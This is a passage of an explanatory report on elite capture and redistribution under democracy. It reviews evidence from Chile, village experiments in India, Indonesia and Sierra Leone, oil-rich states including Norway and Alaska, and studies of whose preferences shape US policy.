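Baland and Robinson describe Chilean democracy after 1932 as a compromise between urban groups and the landed elite, who accepted elections partly because they controlled the rural vote. The secret ballot ended that control. The Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei won the presidency in 1964, and the state began taking over large estates in 1969 under a 1967 law. Allende became president in 1970 with the support of the Christian Democrats, who made him promise to respect democratic procedures. The armed forces overthrew him in 1973, and Chileans did not freely elect another president until 1989.

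An elite that can no longer protect its property through elections has less reason to defend them, so effective votes can increase the risk of a coup. Baland and Robinson argue that a law against electoral fraud in Argentina in the 1910s upset the political order and led to the coup of 1930. The link is much less direct in Chile, where the coup came fifteen years after the ballot reform. High inflation, the Cold War and bitter conflict over Allende's policies all contributed to the crisis, so the coup is evidence of the risk of elite reaction but not of the effects of the ballot reform.

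## Village democracy in India, Indonesia and Sierra Leone

In villages, researchers can run tests that they could never run on whole countries. Brazil has only 26 states and a federal district to compare, but a single Indonesian programme pays for projects in about 15,000 villages a year. Village budgets are small enough to check, so a researcher can compare the money a village received with the road it built. A government or aid agency can also choose at random which villages get a new rule, so that villages with and without the rule otherwise differ only by chance.

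Village elections are a less direct test of redistribution, because villages mostly spend money from elsewhere. In the Indian villages described below, local taxes supplied only 12% of council revenue in 2006, so elections mainly decide how to spend outside money rather than how much to tax the rich. Critics of decentralisation also warn that local elites can capture village governments, as Bardhan and Mookherjee (2006) note in *Pro-poor targeting and accountability of local governments in West Bengal*.

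### Landowners and landless voters in India

Foster and Rosenzweig (2022), in *Democratization, Elite Capture and Economic Development*, followed about 250 Indian villages from 1971 to 1999. During those years, state laws and then changes to the national constitution pushed villages to elect councils, called *panchayats*. The share with an elected council rose from 62% in 1982 to 76% in 1999. Before that, the most common ruler was a headman, usually the largest landowner or one of his relatives.

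The study divides villagers into households that own land and households that live on farm wages, because the two groups want different things from a public budget. A farmer's fully irrigated plot would rent for about 50% more than the same farmer's unirrigated plot but needed hardly any more labour, so irrigation did little for hired workers. Farmers with secondary schooling made about 12% more profit per acre, while schooling did not raise the wages of farm labourers. In villages with electricity, 68% of landed households were connected, compared with 42% of landless ones. Employment programmes instead favour the landless, because they hire landless people and, by making labour scarcer, raise the wages that landowners have to pay.

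In Foster and Rosenzweig's model, whoever controls the village budget tries to maximise

(1 − *d*ρ) × welfare of a landed household + *d*ρ × welfare of a landless household

Here ρ is the share of households without land, and *d* is 0 if landowners decide everything and 1 if every household counts equally. Where 60% of households are landless, moving from landowner control to equal say raises the weight on landless households' interests from 0 to 0.6. If landowners captured the new council completely, both *d* and that weight would stay at 0 despite the election.

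The table shows, in percentage points, how an elected council changed a village's chance of having each programme or facility. The figures for road works come from a later version of the study, in which Foster and Rosenzweig (2023) added road works because roads help landless people travel for temporary work.

| | No landless households | 29% landless (average) | 60% landless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation works | +21 | −6 | −36 |
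| Electricity | +25 | −9 | −47 |
| Secondary school | +18 | +3 | −14 |
| Primary school | −66 | −5 | +60 |
| General employment programme | −30 | +8 | +48 |
| Guaranteed employment scheme | −24 | +4 | +34 |
| Road works | −28 | +1 | +31 |

Where most households were landless, elections moved resources from irrigation, electricity and secondary schools to jobs, roads and primary schools. Landless households' food spending also rose by more than half relative to that of landed households, although the margin of error runs from a 7% rise to more than a doubling. At the average landless share, most of the changes were small. Reporting only the average would therefore have suggested that elections hardly mattered, and Dorsch and Maarek made a similar point about averages across whole countries.

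The large changes estimated in the first column are harder to explain. If everyone owns land, ρ is 0 and the formula's result doesn't depend on *d*, so elections should change nothing. Perhaps headmen, as the largest landowners, had neglected small farmers too, which a model with only two groups can't capture.

Villages may also have timed their elections for reasons related to what they wanted to buy. To address this, the study relied on the timing of the state laws, which led villages with many landless households to switch to elections faster. This method would fail if the same states increased anti-poverty spending in those villages at about the same time. But the results were mostly similar when Foster and Rosenzweig compared only villages that switched in 1990 with villages that had not yet held elections, although the result for secondary schools was no longer statistically significant.

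### Majority control and output

Canals and secondary schools raise farm production, so moving money away from them could make a village poorer overall. Suppose an outside grant can pay for either a canal that adds 90 to the harvest or a works programme that pays villagers 100 to build a path. The path is worth 40 to the village, but the harvest falls by 10 because fewer people work in the fields, so the path adds only 30 to output, compared with 90 for the canal.

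Villagers as a whole still do better with the path because it also brings them 100 in wages from outside the village, for a total gain of 130. Landowners prefer the canal because they get most of its benefits and avoid paying higher wages. An elected council in Foster and Rosenzweig's model chooses the path, so ending elite control in this example makes villagers better off but lowers output.

Landowners do not maximise output either. If the canal added only 20 to the harvest, they would still prefer it to a programme that raised their wage bill, even though the path would add more. In the model, landowners spend more on irrigation and schools than the output-maximising budget would, and elected councils spend more on employment programmes.

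Majority control may therefore have conflicted with growth, but the Indian data do not establish how large the conflict was. Foster and Rosenzweig inferred the likely effect on village output from what councils bought and how much those purchases help farms, rather than measuring total output before and after elections. Where 60% of households were landless, the share of land under irrigation fell by an estimated 53 percentage points, and school enrolment among boys aged 10 to 14 by 49 points. These estimates are so large that they are hard to take literally, and they rest on only three rounds of surveys. The new primary schools might also have raised output in ways that the farm data do not show.

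Foster and Rosenzweig suggest that such differences could explain why country-level studies find different effects of democracy on growth. They cite Narita and Sudo (2021), who applied the method of Acemoglu and colleagues to the years 2001–2019 and found that democracy appeared to reduce growth. The effect in a given country may depend on which groups gain power and whether the spending they want also raises production.

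### Landowners who win fair elections

Landowners can still control particular councils in India, even though the averages show that elites have not completely captured every council. In *Clientelism in Indian Villages* (2015), the economists Siwan Anderson, Patrick Francois and Ashok Kotwal studied villages in the western state of Maharashtra. Elections there were free and fairly counted, turnout was high, and lower castes held council seats. But where Marathas, the dominant landowning caste, owned most of the land, councils did less to bring in programmes for the poor.

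These landowners did not have to threaten poor villagers, who supported them politically in return for help through bad times. The landowners gained because fewer public jobs meant cheaper labour. In Chile, the secret ballot ended landlords' control over their tenants' votes, which had depended on seeing how the tenants voted. Secrecy offers less protection in Maharashtra, where a poor voter may have good reason to keep a landowner's goodwill. By this report's definition, the villages had both broad participation and elite capture.

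The prospect of another election can still restrain a landowner who holds office. Foster and Rosenzweig cite a study by Brown, Genicot and Kochhar (2021) of how council presidents distributed public resources among the streets of a village. Landowning presidents who could not run for re-election favoured streets with more landed households, while presidents who could run again sent more to streets where they could win votes.

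### Audits and invitations in Indonesia

Elections decide who controls a budget, but officials can still steal from it. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested two ways to stop them in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, using a grant from a World Bank-financed national programme. A typical grant of $8,800 was larger than a village's annual budget. The people running the project could steal by billing for rock that never arrived, or by claiming wages for neighbours who had worked for free.

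Olken measured the theft by sending engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. He combined their figures with local prices and wages to estimate what the road had cost, then compared this with the village's accounts. Some sand always blows away or sinks, so his team also built four short test roads, from which nobody stole, to measure normal losses. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

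In a random group of villages, Olken announced before construction that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect the project and read its findings to a village meeting. Other villages had about a 4% chance of an audit. Missing spending was 27.7% without the announcement and 19.2% with it. The margin of error around this difference just includes zero, but when Olken also counted culverts and retaining walls, the fall was about 9 points and statistically significant. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, the audits worked even though many people considered the agency corrupt (*Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*).

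Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money still disappeared. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, which rarely proves theft. Officials may have found another way to benefit. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The average for all households was 30%. Olken thinks this was probably favouritism, though relatives might also have been more reliable workers.

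The second approach was to get more villagers to check the accounts. Project leaders had to explain their spending at three public meetings, but only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults usually came, and most of them belonged to the elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides whom to invite. In some villages, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations handed out, which raised the number of ordinary villagers at a meeting from 16 to 29. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, and a member of the research staff read out a summary of the answers.

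Neither method clearly reduced total missing spending. The estimated falls were 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Corruption came up at slightly more meetings, but serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, remained rare.

Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Villagers did not seem to know more about wage theft than about missing rock, so Olken suspects that the difference lay in what they stood to gain. A labourer who exposes a false wage claim may get his own pay back. Few people will confront the village head to stop the theft of 8% of an $8,800 grant, because that saves only about $700, or 28 cents for each adult in the village.

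Elites also interfered with the comment forms. The forms reduced missing spending only when schoolchildren took them home. Neighbourhood heads who handed out the forms could give more of them to supporters of the village leaders.

Village elites may take less from other programmes than from road projects. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), Vivi Alatas and co-authors studied welfare programmes in Indonesia, partly with an experiment that varied how much influence local leaders had over who received help. Relatives of people in formal office were more likely to receive benefits from some programmes, but the researchers concluded that ending this favouritism would barely increase the programmes' value to society.

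### Participation rules in Sierra Leone

The Indonesian invitations affected only a few meetings, so a longer effort might have changed village politics more. Sierra Leone's government tried such an effort in 2005, a few years after a civil war ended there. The programme, supported by the World Bank, was called GoBifo, which means "move forward" in Krio. Researchers compared the 118 randomly chosen communities that received the programme with 118 others that did not.

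Each chosen community received about $5,000, or $100 per household, for small projects such as latrines, community centres and floors for drying crops. To get the money, it had to set up a development committee that included women and young men, two groups that usually had little say. Staff visited often to train the committee and check that it followed the rules, giving each community a total of six months of support over the first few years.

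The first evaluation, *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), by Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel, found that the programme did not durably change how villages made decisions. The three economists had announced in advance which results they would examine. They showed that someone without such a plan could have picked from the many measures to support either of two opposite conclusions about the programme, both wrong.

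Casey, Glennerster and colleagues returned to all 236 communities in 2016, eleven years after GoBifo's launch, for *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023). Most of what GoBifo had built was still there. From a list of 12 facilities, including wells, latrines and grain stores, GoBifo communities had an average of 3.7 in working order in 2009, compared with 2.7 in the other communities. In 2016, the averages were 3.5 and 2.5. GoBifo communities also still had more traders and more goods for sale.

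The new committees did not last as well. In 2009, GoBifo communities were about 40 percentage points more likely than the others to have a development committee, but by 2016 the gap had fallen to 17 points.

Women and young people gained no detectable influence. The researchers combined many measures of inclusion into an index and expressed effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much communities normally differ from one another. The effect on inclusion was 0.002 in 2009 and 0.036 in 2016, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The 2016 margin of error excludes gains much above 0.11, which would still be small. Across all measures of local institutions, including trust and group membership, the 2016 effect was 0.066, which is statistically significant but less than a third of the effect on buildings and the local economy.

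People interviewed about a programme may say what they think its sponsors want to hear, so the researchers also watched villagers make a real decision. The district councils offered $2,500 grants for the best project proposals, and each community met to nominate people to write one. Observers recorded whether women and young people took part and how much local leaders influenced the discussion. GoBifo had almost no overall effect on either. Nearly every community without the programme also entered the competition, so villagers could evidently organise themselves without years of training.

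Before the analysis, policymakers in Sierra Leone predicted an effect on institutions of around 0.25, nearly four times the actual figure. Of the 23 academics who made forecasts, 11 predicted exactly zero.

GoBifo combined money with participation rules, so the experiment can't show whether villages would have built as much with the money alone. This matters because the first phase cost about $2 million, and grants of $5,000 to each of 118 communities made up only about $590,000 of the total. Much of the rest paid for the training and supervision that were supposed to change village politics. Supervision may have helped to get the latrines built, but it did not give women and young people a lasting say. Short-run experiments in Afghanistan, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo also generally found that similar programmes changed institutions little.

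### Attending, voting and auditing

A secret vote spares villagers from having to oppose an employer or village head in public, but the elite may still set the agenda. Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) describes another Indonesian experiment, in which some villages chose projects at the usual meetings and others by a direct vote of all adults. Villagers were much more satisfied in the villages that voted, but voting had only a small effect on which projects were chosen. In Sweden, by contrast, elected councils spent considerably more on welfare than town meetings did. One possible reason for the difference is that Swedish voters chose the people who would decide on spending for years, while Indonesian voters chose among proposals for a single round of projects.

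Outside auditors can find theft that villagers have little reason to look for. In Indonesia, their findings rarely led to prosecution, but voters could punish village heads instead. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there would fall to about 6%. This estimate is less reliable than the main result because it compares village heads at different points in their terms, which he did not assign at random.

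Audits can also weaken villagers' own efforts. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the road experiment in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, and found that invitations and comment forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Perhaps people saw less need to check the accounts if an official was coming to do it. Olken's small average effect would then combine a large effect in unaudited villages with none in audited ones. An ordinary village in the programme had only a 4% chance of an audit, so the larger effect may better show what villagers can normally achieve.

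## Oil wealth in Norway, Alaska and autocracies

An oil industry can pay for most of a government's spending while employing very few people. The government then needs little work and few taxes from its citizens, so most of them lose the leverage that working and paying taxes would give them. In several earlier cases, votes and leverage changed together. British workers, for example, gained the vote and legal unions at about the same time. Oil-rich places help show whether votes still limit elite capture when citizens have little leverage.

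Most income from oil is rent, the part of the price left after production costs. If a barrel costs $20 to produce and sells for $80, the rent is $60, and whoever controls the field decides who gets it.

### The rentier state

Specialists on the Middle East use the term "rentier state" for a government that gets much of its income from rents paid by foreigners, with only a few of its people helping to produce those rents. The "resource curse" is the broader claim that natural wealth harms a country's politics or economy. Ross (2001) set out the argument about politics in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*

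In early modern England and France, rulers who wanted more revenue had to bargain with taxpayers, and historians trace the growth of representative government partly to those bargains. A ruler with oil can tax lightly or not at all, so he has less reason to bargain, and his subjects have less reason to ask how he spends public money. He can also use the oil money to provide jobs and favours for possible opponents, and to fund police and soldiers to suppress the rest.

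Suppose a government collects 20 in taxes, and a protest movement can stop half of that through strikes and refusal to pay. The government loses 10 of its 20 and probably has to negotiate. If oil brings in another 80, the same protest costs it 10 out of 100.

The argument has weak points. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how rulers spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy. Oil workers may also have a lot of leverage because there are so few of them. In the example, they could stop 80 of the government's 100. A strike by Iranian oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the Shah.

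### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but farm exports did not. He found at least limited support for two explanations of the link, one based on low taxes and patronage and the other on repression.

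Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800, to remove the influence of lasting differences between countries. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found that greater resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

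Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the years since. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person, and for decades afterwards foreign companies kept most of the rent. Governments took over the industry in the 1960s and 1970s. By one estimate, their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with oil became democratic about as often as those without it. After 1980, autocracies without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with a lot of it.

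Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing an oil producer only with its own past. Oil producers became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more.

The timing fits the rentier argument, since oil should strengthen a government only once the government receives the money. However, Andersen and Ross lacked the data to test the effect of nationalisation directly, and the size of their result depends on when they assume the change began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984, neither of which is a large effect.

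Later research mostly supports the claim that oil helps autocracies survive. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on democracy, but a review cited in Ross (2015), *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative effect. Ross also notes that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Studies of investment suggest that autocracies pump less oil than democracies, because companies are wary of drilling in undemocratic and violent countries, which makes it less likely that the link arises from autocrats pumping more.

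Evidence on countries that were already democratic is much more mixed. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, while others find no effect. In Latin America, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, countries with oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil can make the rich in very unequal countries less afraid of democracy, because an elected government can spend oil money instead of taxing them. If so, oil may protect elections partly by sparing the elite from redistribution.

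### Oil money in offshore banks

These studies measure how countries are governed, not who receives the oil money. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues (2017) tried to measure part of that directly. They obtained restricted quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, on the deposits that residents of each country held in foreign banks from late 1977 to 2010. They concentrated on 17 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, whose banks offered secrecy and protection from seizure.

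Rulers often know where to hide such money. Sani Abacha, the military ruler of Nigeria from 1993 to 1998, embezzled between $2 billion and $4 billion and hid it in at least twelve jurisdictions. But individual scandals can't show how common such theft is, or how much of a country's oil income disappears.

To find out, the study used changes in the world oil price. A price rise gives oil-producing countries a windfall that few of their rulers could have caused. If rulers steal part of it, deposits in tax havens should grow faster for oil-rich countries than for oil-poor countries with a similar political system.

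In autocracies, they did. When the oil price doubled, haven deposits from oil-rich autocracies rose by 22% relative to those from oil-poor ones. These deposits were worth about 7% of GDP on average, so the increase came to about 1.5% of GDP. Doubling the price also raised GDP by about 10% in oil-rich countries. Therefore

share of the windfall sent to havens = 1.5% of GDP / 10% of GDP = 15%

The 22% estimate has a wide margin of error, so the share of the windfall that went to havens could be anywhere from about 3% to 28%. In oil-rich countries that were not autocracies, deposits rose by only 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those countries also already kept less money in havens, so even the top of the margin of error implies that only about 2% of the windfall went there.

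Other patterns suggest that the money belonged to people in power. In oil-rich autocracies, haven deposits grew by an extra 4% in each of the three quarters before a scheduled election, when rulers had more reason to worry about losing office. They grew by about 8% a quarter before successful coups in oil-rich countries, although this result is based on only eleven coups. Higher prices for crops and other farm goods, which governments rarely control, had no detectable effect on haven deposits.

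### What the deposits leave out

The deposits don't prove theft, because the bank figures give the owner's country but not the owner's name, and they include money held by companies, households and governments. Andersen and colleagues considered several explanations other than theft and found them less likely. Legitimate savings, for example, should flow to banks in London and Paris as well as to havens, but deposits in havens grew faster. Tax evasion can't explain deposits from Saudi Arabia or Kuwait, which have no income tax.

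The 15% could also be too low. If a minister owns a company in Panama that has a Swiss bank account, the figures assign the money to Panama. The study leaves out such deposits, about a fifth of the total, because nobody can trace their owners. A rougher test suggests these deposits respond even more strongly to the oil price. Bank deposits also make up only about a quarter of the wealth in havens, and most of the rest is in shares and bonds.

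Some elite capture doesn't move money abroad. A president can give his cousin a building contract, and oil companies can lobby an elected parliament for lower taxes. Neither would show up in these data. The result for countries that were not autocracies therefore shows little diversion to secret accounts, but it can't rule out capture by legal means.

The study is also weaker evidence about voting than its headline result suggests. It classes a country as an autocracy if it scores −5 or lower on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, so a country with a score of −4 counts as a nonautocracy despite having nothing like broad participation. When countries were divided into eight groups, only the two most autocratic showed a clear effect. The effect was statistically undetectable even in countries whose legislature contained only the ruling party. Perhaps modest limits on a ruler prevent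 this kind of theft, or perhaps rulers who share power with a party pay off its members at home instead. Either way, the results do not show that free elections were necessary to prevent the theft.

The evidence for a contrast between political systems also depends somewhat on how the study measures oil wealth. The contrast is statistically significant when the study divides countries into oil-rich and oil-poor, but not when it uses oil's exact share of GDP.

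### Norway

Norway discovered its first large oil field in 1969, long after it had become a democracy. Its constitution dated from 1814, nearly all men could vote from 1898, and women could vote on equal terms from 1913. Norway also had experience governing another valuable natural resource, hydropower. In the early twentieth century, parliament let private companies build hydroelectric plants on condition that many of the plants would later pass to the state without payment.

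Oil companies in Norway pay ordinary company tax and a special petroleum tax, which together take 78% of profits. The state also owns stakes in many fields and most of the shares in Equinor, the largest producer. Companies still earn enough to invest, partly because they can deduct their costs, but most of the rent goes to the public.

Norway's parliament set up an oil fund in 1990, now called the Government Pension Fund Global, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The state's net income from oil goes into the fund, which invests only abroad. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline of spending, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. This was first set at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. Under this guideline, if a boom adds 100 kroner to the fund, a government can spend only about 3 kroner more each year. This leaves a minister little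 extra money to buy support before an election, and because the fund invests only abroad, it can't lend to his friends' companies in Norway.

The guideline has no constitutional protection, so any parliamentary majority could abandon it, but voters and parties have kept it for 25 years. In 2025, the fund was worth about 20 trillion kroner, or roughly 3.5 million per resident. Surveys of household wealth leave out the fund, so they show more unequal ownership in Norway than they would if they counted each citizen's share.

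The first step of the rentier argument doesn't apply to Norway, because its government kept taxing people. Withdrawals from the oil fund have covered about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget in recent years, and taxes cover most of the rest. Norwegians therefore still have reason to ask what the government does with their money.

### Alaska

Alaska gives part of its oil wealth directly to residents, and its fund is a model for some proposals to share the profits of AI. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The amendment requires the state to deposit at least 25% of its mineral royalties and related income, and allows it to spend only the fund's investment earnings. Since 1982, nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped it would give people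 a reason to defend the fund.

The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. When oil prices fell and left a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend. The state supreme court upheld his veto the next year. Since 2017, the legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations instead of following the old formula, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

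| Year | Payment per resident | State election that year? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,100 | no |
| 2022 | $3,284 | yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | no |
| 2024 | $1,702 | yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | no |
| 2026 | $1,200 | yes |

The payments for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include energy relief. In 2022, residents received $662 in energy relief on top of a $2,622 dividend (Thiessen, *Alaska dropped over $3,000 in each resident's bank account on Tuesday*, 2022). The latest payment, announced in September 2026, consists of a $1,000 dividend and $200 for energy (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the lowest since payments began, after adjusting for inflation, according to Juneau Independent (2026).

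Legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, which suggests that they fear voters. But high oil prices also help explain some of these payments. The extra $200 in 2026 came from revenue that rose because of the war in Iran.

The dividend competes with public services for the same money. According to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), the fund was worth $83 billion and paid for 50–60% of state operations, while the 2025 dividend cost about $685 million. Only the education and health departments cost more. Cathy Giessel, the Republican majority leader of the state senate, said families would rely less on the dividend if the state had better jobs and public pensions (Fortune, 2023). Poor Alaskans also use schools and clinics, so a smaller dividend does not necessarily leave them worse off.

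Much depends on what else could have paid for those services. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 has the same effect as charging every resident $1,000. A family of four loses $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income.

In the five-person example, the government can raise 1 per person by cutting the equal payment everyone receives or by taxing income at 10%. The cut costs the median voter 1, while the tax costs her 0.35, including her share of the waste. The richest person loses 1 from the cut and 4.05 from the tax. The median-voter model therefore predicts an income tax, yet Alaska has repeatedly cut the dividend and has not brought back its income tax. Elite capture could explain this, but voters who would pay little income tax might also dislike it.

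### Democracy, state capacity and older institutions

Norway and Abacha's Nigeria differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of votes. Norway had free elections, honest tax offices, independent courts and a free press before it had oil. Nigeria became independent in 1960 and had its first military coup six years later. Abacha seized power a few months after an earlier military ruler had annulled a presidential election. Any of these differences might explain why Norway has a public fund and Nigeria lost billions to Abacha.

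Norway also produces far more oil per person than Nigeria, so it could save a large part of the money and still pay for good public services. According to Ross, fuel exports were worth 45% of GDP in Nigeria in 1991 and only 13% in Norway in 1995. But a poor country uses little of its own fuel and has a small economy, and both raise that percentage.

Alaska had been a state for only 17 years when it created its fund, but it belonged to a much older federation. Its governor can't cancel elections or command a national army, and residents can sue in federal court or move to another state. Unlike the dividend, these protections don't depend on Alaskan voters.

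Venezuela comes closer to isolating the effect of elections. It held competitive elections for four decades after 1958, while petroleum rents averaged 30% of GDP over most of that period and beyond. Its courts and civil service were weaker than Norway's, it saved little of its oil revenue, and its democracy later broke down. This suggests that elections alone are not enough to protect oil wealth, although a single country can't show which missing institution mattered most.

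The study of offshore deposits handles part of the problem better, because world oil prices change for reasons that have little to do with how most producers are governed. However, these price changes isolate only the effect of the windfall, not the effect of elections. Autocracies also differ from other countries in wealth, courts and auditing, and the Polity scale combines elections with limits on the ruler's power.

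Norwegians and Alaskans also never lost all their leverage. Petroleum rents averaged about 12% of Norway's GDP in the study's data, so the country still depended on people working outside the oil industry for most of its income. These cases can't show whether voters could still limit elite capture if a government needed almost nothing from its people, as might happen with advanced AI. Kuwait, where petroleum rents averaged 50% of GDP, is closer to that situation, but it did not have broad democratic participation before the oil money arrived.

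## Whose wishes become policy in rich democracies today

Most rich democracies hold free elections, and their governments depend on citizens' work and taxes. Both should limit elite capture. But Bartels (2023) interprets recent research on American politics as showing that affluent people have considerable influence over policy. Much of that research uses a single collection of opinion data, and other political scientists have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data.

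### 1,779 questions about American policy

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected the data from national polls taken between 1981 and 2002. The 1,779 questions each asked whether people favoured a policy change, such as allowing an abortion pill or giving the president a line-item veto. Gilens and his assistants checked whether each change happened within four years.

The polls grouped incomes differently, so Gilens used the answers to estimate support at fixed points on the income scale. The person at the 50th percentile, the median, represents the average citizen, and the person at the 90th represents the affluent. Gilens also recorded which of 43 prominent interest groups supported or opposed each change.

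Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, estimated how well each group's wishes predicted what the government did, first with each group separately and then with all the groups together. The table gives their coefficients, which Bashir (2015) reprinted in a critical review. A higher number means policy follows the group's wishes more closely.

| | Each group separately | All three together |
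|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On their own, average citizens' wishes predict policy well, because average and affluent people usually want the same things. When the wishes of affluent people and interest groups are held constant, those of average citizens make almost no difference. Gilens and Page estimated that a proposed policy change had an 18% chance of passing if one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45% chance if four in five did. For average citizens, the chance stayed near 30% however many were in favour. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Journalists called the United States an oligarchy, a word that Gilens and Page avoided.

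The three groups' wishes together explained only 7.4% of the variation in what passed, so a proposal's fate depends mostly on other factors. The affluent in the data are also not an elite. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires with similar views. They may be right, but their data don't measure such people's views separately.

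### When the rich and the middle disagree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), used the same data to count how often middle-income and affluent people got their way. Majorities of the middle and of the affluent, whom they call the rich, agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions (89.6%). On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bashir found the same split, which contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that average citizens generally lose such disagreements.

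But the 47% overstates the middle's strength. Most proposals fail, and the middle was more often the side that wanted no change. Of its 87 wins, 67 came when a proposal it opposed failed.

| | Proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 78 | 20 (26%) |
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 (37%) |

If the same number of proposals had passed at random, the middle would have won about 98 of the 185 disputes instead of 87. The rich therefore had a modest advantage.

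The poor, at the 10th income percentile, did worse. A proposal passed 38.5% of the time when only the rich supported it, but 20.4% when only the middle and the poor did. When only the poor supported it, the rate was 18.6%, slightly below the 23.8% for proposals that no group's majority supported.

Disagreements between the rich and the middle about taxes, budgets and the economy matter most for elite capture, but Branham and colleagues found only 35 of them. The rich won 20. Of the 19 proposed changes that the middle wanted and the rich opposed, 3 passed, compared with 4 of the 16 that the rich wanted and the middle opposed. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

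Counting majorities also ignores how strongly each group favours a proposal. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Gilens argued that differences in strength of support can matter at least as much as differences between majorities, because strongly supported policies pass much more often than weakly supported ones. Branham and colleagues' figures support this. When both groups supported a change, it passed 44% of the time if the rich favoured it more strongly and 35% of the time if the middle did. Gilens and Page's result comes mostly from proposals like these, on which the two groups broadly agreed.

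### Getting the same result without influence

Middle-income people can get what they want even if politicians listen only to the affluent. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that this happens even when the two groups support a policy at different levels. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% of middle-income people and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on each proposal, but both support school funding more than the minimum wage increase, so a politician who follows either group will start with schools.

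Real preferences look much like this example. Across all questions, the correlation between middle and affluent support is 0.94, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. It is still 0.68 among questions where the groups differ by more than 10 points.

Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that average citizens often win because richer people happen to agree with them, and that he had never claimed they always lose. He also thought the two groups disagree too often for average citizens to be satisfied with what government does. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that average citizens should be about as satisfied as the affluent, who don't always get their way either.

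They were partly arguing about different things. Unequal influence doesn't lead to elite capture when everyone wants the same policy. But a group without influence of its own has no protection if richer people change their minds. That could matter a great deal if a new technology gave the rich different interests from everyone else.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

When two groups' wishes are this similar, it is hard to tell which of them politicians follow. Bashir simulated a world in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and reported that Gilens and Page's method would still find almost no influence for them in over 20% of trials. Gilens reran the code and found two errors. Bashir had made the simulated influence weaker than he intended, and he had kept only about 5% of his simulated datasets, which were not typical.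 Without those errors, the method went wrong in fewer than 1% of trials, so this particular criticism fails.

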